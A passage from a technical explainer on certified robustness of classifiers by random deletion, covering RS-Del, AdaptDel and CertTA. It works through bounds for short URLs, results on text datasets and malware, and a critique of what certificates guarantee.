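A program of 250,000 bytes can lose nearly all of them and still leave the classifier something to work with. Suppose instead that the input is a phishing URL of 40 characters, and that the base classifier flags 99 percent of its copies, so m is 0.99. The bound gives these results:

| Deletion rate p | Characters left on average | Bound after one substitution | Radius with a majority vote | Radius if 5% of copies suffice |
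|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.89 | 6 | 26 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 0.69 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.49 | 0 | 4 |

With a majority vote, certifying even one edit requires deleting at least 51 percent of the characters. Even if all the copies agreed, the deletion rate would have to be at least 50 percent. This requirement is the same for every input, but short strings have too few characters to lose that large a share of them.

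The radius of 6 in the first row is also less plausible than it looks. At a deletion rate of 0.9, a copy of the phishing link `https://login.example.com/account?id=7` might be `tgxo`, which nobody could identify as phishing. About 1.5 percent of the copies of a 40-character URL would be empty, so the base classifier can flag 99 percent of the copies only if it flags the empty string. It would then also flag at least 1.5 percent of the copies of every harmless URL of that length, so none of those URLs could reach 99 percent agreement.

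Lowering the threshold to 5 percent looks more promising. With half the characters deleted, the radius would rise from 0 to 4. Harmless URLs would have almost no certified radius, which is desirable because the URLs close to a bank's address include imitations of it. But the classifier would have to flag nearly all copies of phishing URLs and at most 5 percent of the copies of almost every harmless URL. Neither group of experiments on random deletion tests whether a classifier can do this for URLs.

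Random deletion also destroys the URL's structure. At a rate of 0.5, only one copy in 32 of the phishing link still begins with `https:` or `http:`. Most copies therefore can't provide features that need a parser, such as the registrable domain or the number of query parameters, so the base classifier has to work from raw characters.

A defender could instead parse the URL once and delete whole components, as Huang and colleagues delete whole instructions. If the defender always kept the scheme and host, the copies would parse, but the certificate wouldn't cover changes to either. The rest of the phishing link has only two components, a path segment and a query parameter. A majority vote would still require a deletion rate of at least 50 percent to certify a change to one of them.

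### Deletion rates that depend on length

A single deletion rate suits inputs of similar length. If the rate is low enough for short inputs, it gives long ones a smaller radius than they could support. *AdaptDel*, by most of the same researchers, lets the rate increase with length. For an input of n words, the rate is

ψ(n) = max(p_min, 1 − k/n)

where p_min is a minimum rate and k is the number of words to keep on average from a long text. With k at 23 and a minimum of 90 percent, a film review of 230 words or fewer loses 90 percent of its words. One of 460 words loses 95 percent, which again leaves about 23.

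The minimum deletion rate prevents short inputs from having a certified radius of zero. When the researchers lowered it to 50 percent, the median film review was not certified against even a single edit. Adjusting the rate to the length therefore can't give a short URL a useful certificate.

A variable rate also complicates the proof. With a fixed rate, substituting a word leaves the probability of every shared copy unchanged, and inserting a word reduces all of these probabilities by the same factor. With a variable rate, inserting a word also raises the deletion rate for the whole text, so copies with many words lose more of their probability than copies with few.

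The bound has to allow for the worst case, in which the votes for the winning class come from the copies whose probability falls most. Finding that case is a form of the *knapsack problem*, which involves choosing the best set of items with different weights and values. Each copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original text and whose value is its probability under the altered text. The aim is to find the lowest total value for a total weight of at least m − 1 + ψ^c, where c is the number of words the attacker deleted or replaced. Taking copies in increasing order of value per unit of weight gives a safe lower bound.

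Because the rate depends only on length, the bound depends only on how many words the attacker inserts, deletes and replaces. A program can therefore check every combination of these three numbers that adds up to one edit, then two, and so on until the proof fails. If the rate depended on the words themselves, the program would have to check every possible altered text.

### Results on four kinds of text

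*AdaptDel* tests the method on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, film reviews from IMDB, spam emails from SpamAssassin and unreliable news from the LUN collection. The average text length ranges from 134 to 270 words across these datasets. Because the method treats the network as a black box, it can use RoBERTa, a transformer, as the base classifier.

AdaptDel+ is a tuned version that sorts texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. In the table, the first figure is accuracy in percent and the second is the mean certified radius in words. (The paper's main results table mislabels two of the datasets, but its other tables make clear which is which.)

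| Data | No deletion | Fixed rate of 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.3 | 58.6, 0.75 | 57.0, 0.99 | 56.2, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.5 | 88.3, 2.35 | 88.0, 2.86 | 88.1, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.0 | 97.8, 5.03 | 97.7, 6.25 | 96.9, 12.35 |
| LUN | 99.2 | 98.2, 4.94 | 97.9, 5.65 | 95.1, 10.69 |

AdaptDel+ increased the mean radius by over 50 percent on average, mainly because of the spam and news results. AdaptDel without the tuning increased it by about 23 percent, so the paper's claim of over 50 percent for the adaptive methods is true only of AdaptDel+.

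These radii are measured in words, which the researchers separate at white space. A URL in an email is then a single word, so one edit can replace it with any other URL. A certificate for a spam email thus covers a spammer who changes only the link. It gives no information about a classifier that takes only the link as input.

### What the size of a region means

*AdaptDel* claims a gain of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median number of texts that a certificate covers. With AdaptDel+, this number rose from about 10³⁹ under the fixed deletion rate to about 10⁷³ on SpamAssassin, rose by 29 orders of magnitude on LUN, and fell slightly on IMDB. AdaptDel without the tuning gained at most about one order of magnitude on any dataset.

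Counting the texts that each certificate covers is fairer than comparing radii directly, which would put the method with the broader certificate at a disadvantage. RanMASK, an older method, hides words instead of deleting them and covers only substitutions, so its radius of 5 covers far fewer texts than a radius of 5 for all kinds of edit.

But the count grows extremely fast. A single edit to one of these texts can produce about 10⁷ different texts, because the attacker can put any vocabulary word at any position. The gain of 34 orders of magnitude on SpamAssassin corresponds to an increase of about seven words in the mean radius.

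Most of the texts in the region are also useless to an attacker because they replace words at random and make no sense. The same would be true of structured strings. Only about 14 percent of the byte strings within one edit of the host label `example` are valid names, and the share falls by a similar factor with each further edit. At a radius of 6, counting all byte strings instead of only valid names would make the region look roughly 100,000 times larger without covering any more attacks. Some of the valid strings would also have a different true label, as with single-letter changes to a host name.

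Excluding invalid strings wouldn't increase the radius under these proofs either, because the bounds depend only on the number and kind of edits. Huang and colleagues accept this for executable files. They argue that covering broken programs only makes a certificate stronger than it needs to be, and that it is very hard to specify which files behave like the original. Both points are right, but they mean that the size of a certified region doesn't measure security. A more useful measure would be the share of the attacker's working alternatives that the region contains, which is practically zero for GAMMA.

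The attack tests in *AdaptDel* cover only the version without the tuning, so they don't show whether a larger region helps in practice. Under one attack that replaces words, that version classified 57.5 percent of 200 film reviews correctly, compared with 58.0 percent for the fixed rate.

### Network traffic

When an attacker can make only a few kinds of change, a certificate can address those changes directly. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for classifiers that analyse network traffic, where an attacker can pad packets to make them longer, delay them, or insert dummy packets. Yan and colleagues call padding and delay additive changes and insertion a discrete change. They design their certificates to work with different kinds of model and representations of traffic.

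Edit distance alone would describe this attacker badly. If each packet counted as one symbol, a delay of a millisecond and a delay of a minute would both be one substitution. A limit on how far each number may change would also be inadequate, because a dummy packet shifts the position of every later packet. The threat model needs separate limits for the padding, the delays and the number of added packets. A similar threat model for executable files would limit the number of added sections instead of the number of added bytes.

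### Whether the input was already attacked

Researchers calculate certificates for unaltered test files whose true class they know. A detector in use receives files whose class and history are unknown. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate therefore doesn't show whether the input has already been attacked. The objection comes from inside the field, since Benjamin Rubinstein co-wrote this paper as well as RS-Del and AdaptDel.

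Suppose an attacker alters a piece of malware with GAMMA, and RS-Del classifies it as harmless. If enough of the copies agree, RS-Del also issues a certificate. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that further small edits won't change a wrong verdict. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that assigns every input to the same class with 75 percent confidence. It would certify every input even though it can't tell the classes apart.

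They also worry that an attacker who can see the certified radii can use them to narrow the search for a successful evasion, and that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, and consider the absence of a certificate the only information a defender can reliably act on.

One reply is that edit distance is the same in both directions. If the attacker made at most r edits and the altered file has a certificate of radius r or more, the original file also lies within the certified region. The certificate then shows that the attack didn't change the classifier's verdict, although it can't detect the attack itself. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker is limited in this way, but rightly point out that it may still be wrong. The reply also depends on knowing the attacker's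 limit, and nothing limits GAMMA to 137 bytes.

The objection applies less to certified accuracy than to individual certificates. The 91 percent figure comes from unaltered files with known labels, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy for such files. It can help a defender choose between detectors before using one, but not decide whether to trust a particular file.

A defender can also issue certificates only for files it flags as malicious. With the voting threshold t at 0.5 percent, the median certified radius was 506 bytes for malware and 0 for harmless files. Malware that the classifier missed would then usually have no certificate to make it look trustworthy, and few attackers want a harmless file to be certified as malicious.

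Keeping the radii secret would protect less. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate them, and the proof holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the system. Publishing a radius can't make an attack inside it succeed, but it can save the attacker from wasting time on such attacks.

For URLs, the objection is strongest when a phisher registers a new host with an ordinary-looking name. A certificate that the classifier will still label the address "harmless" after six edits gives a visitor no reason to trust the address.
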